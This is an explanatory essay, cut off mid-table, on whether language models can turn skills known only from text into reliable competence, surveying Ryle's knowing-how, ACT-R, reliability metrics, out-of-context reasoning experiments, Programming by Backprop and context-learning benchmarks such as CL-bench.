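# Can AI models turn skills described only in text into reliable competence without practice or feedback?

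## What separates knowing a description from having a skill

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. Its training text describes nearly every skill that people have written about, such as bluffing at poker, pruning a pear tree, culturing a virus or breaking into a server. The model has read these descriptions without practicing the skills. People who want to delegate work to such models need to know whether that reading amounts to competence, as do people who worry about misuse.

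A language model can state a rule correctly and still not follow it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em and write down their estimates, their rule and their decision at every turn. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, estimated its equity (roughly, the share of the pot it could expect to win) at 0.42 and its pot odds (the price of staying in, as a share of the pot) at 0.167. It correctly restated the rule, which was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. Its equity exceeded the pot odds by 0.253, so the rule required a raise, but Haiku called, giving the hand's "marginal strength" as its reason.

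The model had the rule and the numbers, and the comparison takes one addition. When Wang added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications of this kind fell by about half, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. What does a model need besides a correct description to act on it reliably, and can it become reliable without practice?

### Knowing that and knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing that" something is the case from "knowing how" to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the distinction with a swimming lesson. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil now knows a true answer to the question of how to swim, but may still be unable to swim.

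Ryle had a sharper version, adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still doesn't draw the inference, and the teacher can keep adding truths forever without changing this. For Ryle, a person shows knowledge of a rule through "performances which conform to the rule", not by reciting it. Haiku's poker hand is an almost pure example of reciting a rule.

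Most philosophers accepted Ryle's view until 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that. On their account, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim, and to grasp this in a suitably practical form. Critics reply that the "practical form" already assumes the ability it was supposed to explain.

Carlotta Pavese's proposal in that dispute is useful whichever side is right. She models the practical form on a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular system can already execute and ways of combining them. If that is roughly correct, a description can be enough for a system that can already perform every part and combine them. For example, a cook who can make a roux can follow a recipe that starts with "make a roux," but a beginner needs that step explained.

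Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, which a person can state, from procedural knowledge, which is the ability to carry out a procedure on a new case. ACT-R, a theory built by the Carnegie Mellon psychologist John Anderson, explains how people get from stated rules to working skills. A learner first holds the instructions as declarative knowledge and has to interpret them step by step, which is slow and produces many errors. According to Anderson and Schunn (2000), in *Implications of the ACT-R Learning Theory*, many small condition-action rules called productions later replace this step-by-step interpretation. For example, when the goal is to add two digits in a column and their sum is 7, a production has the learner write 7 in the column. To form a production, a learner needs a goal they are actually trying to reach and an example of someone reaching a similar goal.

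Explanations still matter in this theory because they guide how the learner interprets the example. A child who sees 8 − 3 = 5 in a subtraction column may infer the rule "subtract the bottom digit from the top one" or "subtract the smaller digit from the larger one". Both rules fit the example, but the second gives the wrong answer when the larger digit is at the bottom.

A learner can form a production in a moment but needs much longer to use it reliably. In one set of experiments that Anderson and Schunn cite, people had to practise a rule as many as 40 times before it became reliable. In ACT-R, the chance of retrieving a needed fact is 1/(1 + Ce^(−c(A+S))), where A is the activation of the fact, S is the strength of the production that retrieves it, and C and c are constants. A and S both rise with use, so accuracy approaches 1 with diminishing gains. According to Anderson, Fincham and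 Douglass (1997), learners also stop going back to the worked example with practice, because a general rule has replaced it.

This is a theory about people, and it would be rash to apply it directly to language models. A model may have been trained on thousands of worked sums, while a child has seen dozens, and nobody has shown that a model's weights divide neatly into facts and productions. But a model, like a person, can probably have a rule without using it dependably, so a test of one is a poor test of the other.

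Research on language models has sometimes used the terms "declarative" and "procedural" without distinguishing descriptions from skills. In *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave models either "declarative" hints, the facts needed for a question, or "procedural" hints, a plan for solving it. The facts helped more on most of their 13 datasets. But a plan in a prompt is still a description, so the experiment did not test practised skill.

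### Where a model meets text and feedback

Developers usually build a model in stages, and "learned" means something different at each. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. The error signal measures only how well the model predicted the text. Training on a pump manual, for example, corrects the model's predictions of the manual's words but doesn't test whether following those predictions would make a pump run.

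Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, often example answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it after training. Instructions and examples in a prompt can change what the model does in that session, but they don't change its weights.

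Practice means attempting the task itself, or a close stand-in, with results that change later behaviour. Feedback is any signal about how an attempt went, such as an error message, a reward or a correction. Reinforcement learning (RL) provides both by updating the model's weights. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error and tries again gets both in its context, without training. Twenty attempts that each start from the same blank session are not practice, because none of them can draw on the earlier ones.

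Skills that a model knows only from text are therefore a narrow category, which excludes any skill it has also learned through demonstrations (worked examples), trial runs, rewards, error messages or human correction.

Models learn hardly any popular skill from descriptions alone, because pretraining text also contains many records of other people's practice and feedback. A chess primer prints the rules and then a hundred annotated games. A programming forum includes a broken script, the error it produced and a suggested fix. Current assistants have also been trained with reinforcement learning on some tasks, so even when a particular skill is new to them, general habits such as checking a result may not be. Most real cases are mixed, so it makes more sense to ask how much practice a model has had, and of which parts of the skill, than whether it has had any.

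*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that training on a mixture of instructions and worked examples helps less than one might hope. Next-token training treats "To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts" and "56 × 76 = 4256" as equivalent prediction problems, so, the paper argues, nothing links the procedure to the calculation. As evidence, it measures distances between a model's internal representations of instructions and of worked calculations, and finds the two separated. The point about the training objective seems right, but the evidence is too weak to show that stated procedures cannot fix poor execution. Representations can lie far apart and still influence one another, and when a textbook page puts a procedure beside its worked result, using the procedure can help the model predict the result.

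### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

"The model can do it" might mean that it did it once in fifty tries or that it does it whenever asked. Reliability is how often a single attempt succeeds, and how steady that rate is across repeats and variations of the task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the usual measures for AI agents, models that act through software tools. Take one fixed task and suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

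- a single attempt succeeds with probability p, also written pass@1;
- at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- all k attempts succeed with probability p^k, which benchmarks report as pass^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that fifty independent attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so its pass@50 is about 92%. A headline could report that figure even though the model fails any single attempt 95% of the time and has a one in 8,000 chance of succeeding three times in a row.

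The 92% figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. Picking one of the fifty at random gives a correct result only 5% of the time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced pass^k, accordingly associates pass@k with work such as programming, where automatic tests can verify an answer, and uses pass^k for work such as customer service, where each attempt has to be right. Whatever identifies the successful attempt is itself feedback, and its quality limits the result. Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt but also one wrong attempt in ten. Fifty attempts yield on average 2.5 correct ones and 47.5 wrong ones, and the checker accepts 4.75 of the wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted attempts are correct.

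The check can be used for training as well as selection. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking under a hotel's policy, with programs that inspect the final state of the records. The result of each check can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL). Training therefore has something to reinforce if a model succeeds one time in twenty, but almost nothing if it never succeeds.

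Their results for current systems, based on twenty attempts per task, vary widely by measure. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts. It solved 89.35% of tasks at least once but only 10.93% all twenty times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, at 66.50%, and solved 47.53% of tasks all twenty times.

These figures also show why the formulas apply to one task at a time. If Qwen had a 51.70% chance of passing every task, its chance of passing any given task twenty times in a row would have been about two in a million. It did so on more than a tenth of the tasks, so the average must combine tasks it was nearly certain to pass with tasks it was nearly certain to fail.

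Small samples can also give misleading estimates of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting a measured success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low an answer on average. The error is severe when successes are rare. If the true success rate is 5%, a tester who makes ten attempts will see no successes about 60% of the time, and would then calculate a pass@50 of zero when the true value is 92%. The paper recommends making n attempts, where n is at least k, counting the c successes, and computing the chance that k attempts drawn from those n would include a success.

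Even an exact success rate, p, doesn't fully describe reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety (how much damage a failure does). Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time scores 0.81 because it fails so consistently, so consistency and success need to be measured separately. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

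### What a fair test needs

Testing what a model can do from a description alone requires a skill that was absent from its earlier training. New questions don't guarantee that the skill is new. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses some poems from competitions held after the models' training had ended, which prevents the models from remembering the answers, but their training data surely included rhyme.

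Puzzles with invented rules come closer to testing a skill known only from its description. In one from *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a "big fox" owns seven "ashen frosts". A fox in a "celestial garden" starves, and a starving fox drops three "forbidden voids" and loses two ashen frosts for each void it drops, so a big fox in the garden should end up with one. The model had every rule available but applied only the one about big foxes and answered seven. No forum thread contains this puzzle, but solving it takes subtraction and the chaining of conditions, both of which models have met many times. A skill with no familiar parts would be hard even to describe, so such a test isolates the ability to combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar order.

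The test must also withhold demonstrations, so the prompt may give the rules but no solved examples. Each attempt should start fresh, without error messages or hints from earlier attempts. The tester should report every attempt, because picking the best one would reintroduce feedback.

Finally, a test of skill has to score how well the model performs the task. The seven models that Mancoridis and colleagues studied, all now old, defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an instance of a concept they had just defined correctly. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. Newer models still have this gap on some tasks. In *RuleTrek* (2026), the best of 11 models averaged 60.43% on applying rules to complex scenarios, even when given the verified rules.

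A tester also can't judge a model's skill from the quality of the instructions without having the model attempt the task. *Evaluating and Understanding Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Language Models* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, found that predicting models' performance from a task's instructions remains difficult.

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a complete list of basic arithmetic operations to perform on two numbers and scored their answers against those computed by a separate program. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step lists to 20% on 95-step lists. Because the test scores execution, a fluent explanation is unlikely to pass as competence, but arithmetic is far from an unpractised skill.

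A careful tester would also run the same attempts without the description as a control. If the score doesn't change, the model either already had the skill or gained nothing from the text.

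## How descriptions seen in training become behaviour

Language models use instructions or examples in their prompts through in-context learning. They can also use information from their training that the prompt doesn't contain, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. Training data contains far more text about skills than anyone could paste into a prompt, so most of that text can affect a model's behaviour only through what the model learned in training.

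### Seven chatbots known only by description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned language models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". Of the other three, one answers incorrectly, one picks out a name from the input, and one labels the input's sentiment. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' responses. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question, but did not say what that chatbot does.

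Berglund and colleagues first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on 300 copies of each one-sentence chatbot description. The model scored at most 6%, against 2% before training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. They checked by hand that none of the paraphrases demonstrated the task. Adding demonstrations of three other chatbots, whose tasks were not in the test, raised the score to 37% with one wording of the test prompt, but scores with other wordings ranged from 5% to 42%. Demonstrations without paraphrases gave no improvement over the untrained model.

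Nobody knows exactly why paraphrasing mattered so much, but an experiment by Berglund and colleagues suggests a possible reason. They fine-tuned a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014". The model did not then produce Smith's name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Training on a sentence makes its later words more likely after its earlier ones, but does little for the reverse order. Three hundred copies of one sentence may therefore teach a model little more than how to finish that sentence, while 300 different wordings may teach it to connect the chatbot and its task in different orders.

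Larger models did better. With the wording that gave 37%, the four sizes of GPT-3 scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked, so the larger ones were mainly better at acting on what they recalled. Some of that gain arises because small models also do these tasks worse when the description is in the prompt.

With that same wording, the largest GPT-3 scored zero on German, although summaries of this experiment usually say that a model read about Pangolin and then answered in German. It also scored zero on incorrect answers, 10% each on names and sentiment, 60% on calling codes, and 70% on opposites. It scored 100% on Quokka, but there it only had to recite Quokka's one line, which appears in the chatbot's description. Without Quokka, the average falls to about 25%.

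Models did answer in German in a harder version of the test, where the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot. They had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with what they had read about Pangolin. With one prompt wording, GPT-3 models answered most of these questions in German, although no model averaged more than 9% across all the chatbots. A model that makes this two-step inference but fails the one-step version has only an unreliable grasp of the description.

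Descriptions had a much larger effect when training with rewards followed. Berglund and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, and asked it in English, as Pangolin, for film reviews. The reward for a reply y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y),

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and is_german is 1 for a German reply and 0 otherwise. A model that had never read about Pangolin learned to write glowing English reviews, stuck at a reward of 0.94 and never discovered the German bonus. A model that had read the descriptions was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. The descriptions had led this model to try German, which gave reinforcement learning (RL) something to strengthen.

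In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the reverse inference, from a chatbot's behaviour to its name. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, showed it a conversation in which its own replies were in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin", the name of the German-speaking chatbot, at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no conversation. It could not identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none.

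They also trained GPT-4o over seven rounds to use more words beginning with a vowel, which is how their chatbot Axolotl talks. A copy that had read about Axolotl began about half its words with a vowel after four rounds, a level that an ordinary copy took seven rounds to reach. They tried this with only one behaviour, and the smaller model showed no benefit. Still, the result agrees with the film-review finding that a description can reduce the practice a model needs even when it can't replace that practice.

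### Programming by Backprop

Answering in German is a style of reply, but many skills are procedures, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to carry out procedures from their text alone. "Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the method that works out how to change each weight to reduce the model's error.

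Let s be an instruction, such as the source code of a program, and c a short piece of text that points to it, such as its name. Let x be an input and y the correct output. Training can then reduce either of two losses:

- the declarative loss, −log p(s | c), which is high when the model predicts the text of the instruction badly;
- the execution loss, −log p(y | c, x), which is high when the model predicts the result of following the instruction badly.

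A low declarative loss doesn't show that the model can follow the instruction. Cook and colleagues therefore gave the model execution examples for some instructions and tested it on others.

The experiments used two orders of training. In the proactive order, the model first trains on the text and executions of one set of instructions, then on only the text of the instructions in the test. In the retroactive order, it first trains on the text of every instruction, then on executions of those outside the test. Neither order includes executions of the tested instructions.

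One of their randomly generated programs is small enough to follow by hand:

```
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

Suppose Blaankle is one of the tested programs and the order is proactive. The model first trains on the code of 100 other functions, with 30 worked executions of each, which show how a line such as "t0 = x + x" acts on a number. It then trains on Blaankle's code, introduced by a phrase from one of 20 templates, in five passes over the data. Neither stage includes an execution of Blaankle.

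A test word problem asks for the Blaankle of −7 without giving the code. The model has to recover the code from the name, substitute −7 for x, add to get −14, take the absolute value, multiply by 1, and answer 14. If it recovers the doubling but not the absolute value, it will answer −14. It would still be right for every positive input, so a test that used only positive numbers could make partly recovered code look like a learned skill.

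Before training, every model scored zero on these programs because the names are made up. Either stage alone left accuracy between negligible and low. With both stages, Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, averaged 37% on programs it had never seen executed.

The second stage is ordinary training on text. Each small step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L, where L is the declarative loss and η is the step size. In a model that has skipped the first stage, this step mostly stores words. Cook and colleagues propose that after the first stage, the same step also moves the weights in a direction that helps execution. Their results fit this account, but they inferred it from the scores and did not measure the direction of the steps.

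The two stages may not need to be separate. When Cook and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on all the data in a single mixture, accuracy approached the two-stage result as they repeated the code of the tested programs more often. They suspect that the early repetitions are wasted because the model has not yet learned how code relates to results. Pretraining also uses a single mixture and repeats popular procedures many times, so something similar probably happens there, though less efficiently.

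The paper's subtitle says that an instruction is worth 100 examples. Cook and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same first stage of training, then had one read a program's code while the other trained on worked executions of the program. Reading the code worked at least as well as training on up to 100 executions. But the model needed 3,000 executions of other programs before it could learn a new one from its code. This saves examples overall for someone with hundreds of programs to teach, but for a single program it requires far more examples than it saves.

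Learning from a description can also make a model more consistent across cases, which more examples would not necessarily do. Cook and colleagues invented three variations on classical ciphers and taught them to GPT-4o. One version of the model learned from examples in which some alphabet shifts appeared much more often than others, as they do on the web, where a shift of 13 is especially common. Its accuracy fell when the shift changed. A version that learned from the cipher's code stayed accurate across shifts, because the code covers all of them equally. Training on both the code and the uneven examples worked best.

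The method also worked outside programming. Cook and colleagues generated 200 artificial grammars, gave the models example sentences for half of them and only the formal rules for the rest, and checked the models' sentences with a parser. Training with either stage alone did about as well as random strings of words, while training with both did far better. The models wrote their sentences without working through the rules first.

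The results are less encouraging for most written advice. Models learned programs better from code than from plain English descriptions, although the difference shrank in larger models. English descriptions of real skills are also much vaguer than "takes an input value, doubles it, and then returns the absolute value". Even after training, models executed programs less reliably from memory than with the program in the prompt, which is one reason developers give agents manuals and skill documents when they need them.

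#### Imitation or reward in the second stage

In the retroactive order, the model reads every program first, and the second stage then has to teach it to execute them. Cook and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In supervised training, the model imitates worked executions. In RL, it receives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for failing to give an answer in that format.

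RL worked considerably better than supervised training. Under supervised training, the model first memorised the executions it was trained on and only later got better at programs it had merely read. Under RL, it got better at those programs sooner and by more. A third method, which learns from good and bad answers collected in advance, fell between the two in a test on Llama-3.1-8B. Seeing wrong answers as well as right ones seems to help, and learning from its own attempts seems to help the model further.

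So practice on some programs improved performance on others that the model had never practised. But on problems from Leetcode, a competitive programming site, the retroactive order did no better than training on executions alone. Models have usually seen many similar problems in pretraining, so they probably had little knowledge from reading that they weren't already using.

### Why stored knowledge goes unused

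When a model fails to act on something it has read, it may never have stored the information, or it may have stored it in a way that the current request doesn't retrieve. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these possibilities using made-up countries and capitals. They first trained one copy of a small model, Pythia-410M, on a set of facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". They trained a second copy on the same facts in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on new facts, all written as statements.

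Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new facts. When prompted with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy that had seen only statements scored 0.0%, while the copy that had earlier practised with different forms scored 97.7%. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts left its score at zero. Even a model that had practised with wrong capitals scored 63.9% on the list entry.

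This resembles the proactive order in Programming by Backprop, where training on some material determines what a model can do with material it reads later. It also means a score of zero on one wording is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, which matters to anyone testing for dangerous capabilities. Jang and colleagues took the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) from a request that worked and substituted them just before the answer to the failing request, which then succeeded 96.3% of the time.

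Retrieving one fact is easier than using two together. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters on new facts from biomedicine and academic publishing. For example, a model might learn that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then be asked which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos. The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required combining them. Dai and colleagues call this the Knowing–Using Gap. It differs from the knowing-doing gap, in which a model fails to act on a correct rule it has just stated.

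Their explanation concerns where in the network a fact is stored. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. To answer a chained question, the model must find the gene early enough for later layers to look up the drug. Dai and colleagues tested whether the information was present but in the wrong place. They copied the model's representation of the question's starting point (here, "embryo") from one layer into another, let the model finish, and repeated this for every pair of layers.

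Copying representations between the best pair of layers raised accuracy on chained questions by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. On the biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. The copying added no new information, so the model must already have contained much of what it needed. The most useful copies moved representations from early or late layers into the middle ones, where the chaining seems to take place. Dai and colleagues think that ordinary training stops too soon to do this. Once the model can recall a fact, its error on that fact is close to zero, so there is almost no training signal left to move the fact into the layers that would use it.

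The 50.4% is an upper bound, because the researchers picked the best layers by checking which ones gave the right answers. Copying in the representation of an unrelated fact also helped a little, raising accuracy to 19.4%. Having the same model write out its reasoning first was simpler and raised accuracy to 39.0%, about 70% of the improvement from copying. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got only about 15% of the improvement that way. It seems that a larger model can often get around badly placed knowledge by writing down the intermediate answer and reading it back.

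Dai and colleagues then addressed this problem during training by adding a loss that pulls a middle layer's representation of the entity towards the representation in a later layer. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in two Llama models, with no loss of recall and no chained questions in the training data. These experiments tested facts rather than skills, but executing Blaankle from memory also requires retrieving something and then computing with it, so a remembered procedure could plausibly fail in the same way.

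### Writing a document into the weights in one step

Fine-tuning on hundreds of paraphrases is slow. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to do the job in a single pass. It reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the main model's weights. During its training, the researchers compared the main model's answers with the document in the prompt against its answers with only the adapter. The second network learned to make the two match. In symbols, it minimises

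KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x) ),

where c is the document, x a question, y an answer, θ the original weights and H(c) the adapter. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

Once trained, the second network absorbs a new document in less than a second, while the usual approach of training on questions about the document took 40 seconds to several minutes. On a standard reading-comprehension test, the adapted model achieved 82.5% of the original model's score with the passage in its prompt. It could also retrieve a four-digit number from a text several times longer than its prompt could hold.

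These results all concern information. Charakorn and colleagues tested whether models could retrieve hidden numbers, answer questions about documents and label images. They did not test whether a model could carry out a new procedure from a document in its weights. In the closest test, they wrote the question into the weights and left the passage in the prompt. The model's answers then recovered 58.7% of the wording of the correct answers, compared with 74.0% in the normal arrangement. So an adapter can carry some sort of request, but the model could already answer questions about a passage.

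The method can also worsen a model's performance on other tasks, which could limit the usefulness of a skill stored this way. When Charakorn and colleagues wrote the sentence "You are a useful assistant" into the weights and then asked unrelated questions, the model's score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. They suspect that the second network had learned to treat every question as being about the document it had just processed.

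### Did the model already have the behaviour?

These results may not show that any model learned a skill from a description. GPT-3 could already write German, give opposites and supply calling codes before it was trained on the descriptions of Pangolin and Aardvark, so the descriptions may only have attached a new name to an old ability. Berglund and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, and suggest that a tougher test would use tasks with no examples in pretraining.

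Evidence from inside the models supports the sceptic, at least for some tasks. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. In one task, they fine-tuned it to choose consistently between safe and risky options, and it could then correctly describe itself as cautious or risk-seeking. The fine-tuning had simply added nearly the same vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations whatever the text was about. Wang and colleagues got a similar result by training a single vector directly instead of fine-tuning the model.

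Wang and colleagues propose that the model already represents concepts such as caution, and that training finds the direction that activates one of them. For the safe version of the model, the words most closely associated with that direction included "cautious" and "lowering". But these tasks went from examples to descriptions, the opposite of the route Berglund and colleagues studied, and Wang and colleagues did not examine models trained on descriptions of chatbots.

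*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then behaved more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A list of bird names doesn't show how people of that period thought about other things, so the model must have learned that in pretraining.

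The objection is weaker against Programming by Backprop, where the programs were random combinations of loops, conditions and arithmetic. A model might already have a habit of doubling a number and dropping the minus sign, but it is unlikely to have one for every longer program, so the text must have supplied the order of the steps. The model could already run simple Python, as it shows when the program is in the prompt, much like the cook in Pavese's account who could already make a roux. Its zero score before training proves only that it did not recognise Blaankle.

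The grammars are a more doubtful case. Cook and colleagues generated them all from a small set of choices, such as whether the verb comes before the object and whether adjectives come before nouns. A model could learn those choices from the 100 grammars with example sentences. It would then only have to remember which settings each new grammar used, which takes more learning than triggering one existing behaviour but less than learning a grammar from scratch.

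The sceptic would be clearly wrong if training on a description gave a model an ability it lacked even with that description in its prompt. Neither Berglund and colleagues nor Cook and colleagues report such a case. In Programming by Backprop, models did better with the instruction in the prompt than after training on it. The models in both experiments are old or small by current standards, and scores rose with size, so today's largest models might score above 37% from memory. But larger models also start with more abilities, which makes it harder to find a task that would settle the argument.

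*From Execution to Capability* (2026) starts from scientific problems that its 9-billion-parameter model mostly fails, solving only 8.75%. The researchers trained the model on solutions that a stronger model had produced with the help of written procedures, then tested it without the procedures. It solved 20.00%, compared with 13.75% after training on solutions the same stronger model had produced without procedures. Worked solutions are demonstrations, so this was not learning from description alone. On the held-out problems, the model scored 3.33% before training, 6.67% after training on the ordinary solutions and 10.00% after training on the procedure-guided ones. These scores are one, two and three problems out of thirty, a difference that could easily be luck.

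## Manuals, grammar books and skill documents read at the moment of use

A developer who wants a model to follow a new procedure can put the instructions in the prompt instead of training on them. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the document, the task and whatever the model has already written. If d is the document, x the task and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the answer, then

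p(y | d, x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | d, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Following a manual doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that has done so in a thousand sessions is no better at the task in the next one. Without the manual, it performs no better than if it had never read it.

A model with the text in view no longer has to recall Blaankle's code from its name, but it still has to find the relevant passage at each step and do what it describes.

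An AI agent also gets the output of each command it runs, including error messages, so its score reflects trial and error as well as reading. Tests in which a model answers from the text alone better isolate what the text contributes.

### Material that no model had seen

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built such a test, called CL-bench. Experts wrote 500 bodies of material that was rare or absent in models' training data. Some invented the material, such as a legal system for a fictional country, complete with precedents. Others altered real definitions or technical specifications, or used very recent or obscure sources. The test has 1,899 tasks, and each body of material, with its tasks, took about 20 hours of expert work. As a control, the researchers ran the tasks without the material, and a model solved fewer than 1% of them.

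With the material in the prompt, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of all tasks and 23.8% of those that involved following a procedure. It still scored 21.2% on its low-effort setting, so more reasoning helped only a little.

These scores understate how much of a manual the models follow, because the grading is all or nothing. Another model checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them. If a model met each of 17 criteria 92% of the time, independently, it would pass about 24% of tasks. Real errors cluster, so this calculation is only an illustration. The low score is still the relevant one for someone who needs the whole procedure done correctly.

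Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the material, 61.5% misapplied it and 35.3% broke a formatting instruction, and many did more than one of these. The stronger models ignored less of the material, but every model misapplied it in at least 60% of its failures. The stronger models therefore seem to have been better at noticing what the text contained, but not much better at using it.

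One case tested whether a model could learn a software tool, an invented toolkit for controlling delivery drones, from its documentation. A user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and demanded a function called force_launch_override() to skip the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the documentation contained no such function. However, the alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination, which the user had supplied. Because the model was writing pseudocode, it got no error message about the missing call.

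Success also depended on what the model had to do with the rules. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of tasks that involved finding and applying explicit legal provisions, while most models solved fewer than 15% of tasks that involved a new mathematical formalism. Models are already good at looking up provisions, but working in a new formalism requires them to carry out long sequences of unfamiliar operations.

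Later results don't show clear progress, though they are hard to compare. MiniMax M3 scored 20.5% on LLM Stats' *CL-bench* leaderboard in June 2026. In *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 3.73% and a Gemini Pro model 6.56%. However, GPT-5.4 was also the judge, and the paper attributes the low scores to strict judging and GPT-5.4's formatting errors. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, so 23.7% may not be the current limit.

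Many real manuals rely on pictures, which add another source of error. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MMCL-Bench*, gave models 102 tasks based on visual rules, diagrams, assembly manuals and videos. The best model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, met 76.6% of the individual criteria but passed only 26.5% of the tasks. On a subset of mostly artificial tasks, it passed 37.5% with the original pictures and none without the teaching material. When the researchers wrote out both the material and the test case as clean text, it passed 75%. This is an upper bound, because they also tidied the content. Still, the written description helped the model pass most of these tasks, at least when the rules were simple enough to state cleanly.

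### Learning a language from one grammar book

A manual usually mixes explanations with worked examples, so a model that benefits from it may be learning mainly from the examples. Researchers have separated their effects for Kalamang, a newly documented language missing from models' training data. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues reported that a model could translate between Kalamang and English after reading a 500-page grammar book in its prompt. The model appeared to have learned the language from a description of it.

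But the book also contains more than a thousand translated sentences. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's explanations from its translated sentences and word pairs. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much the characters and words overlap with a reference translation.

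| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
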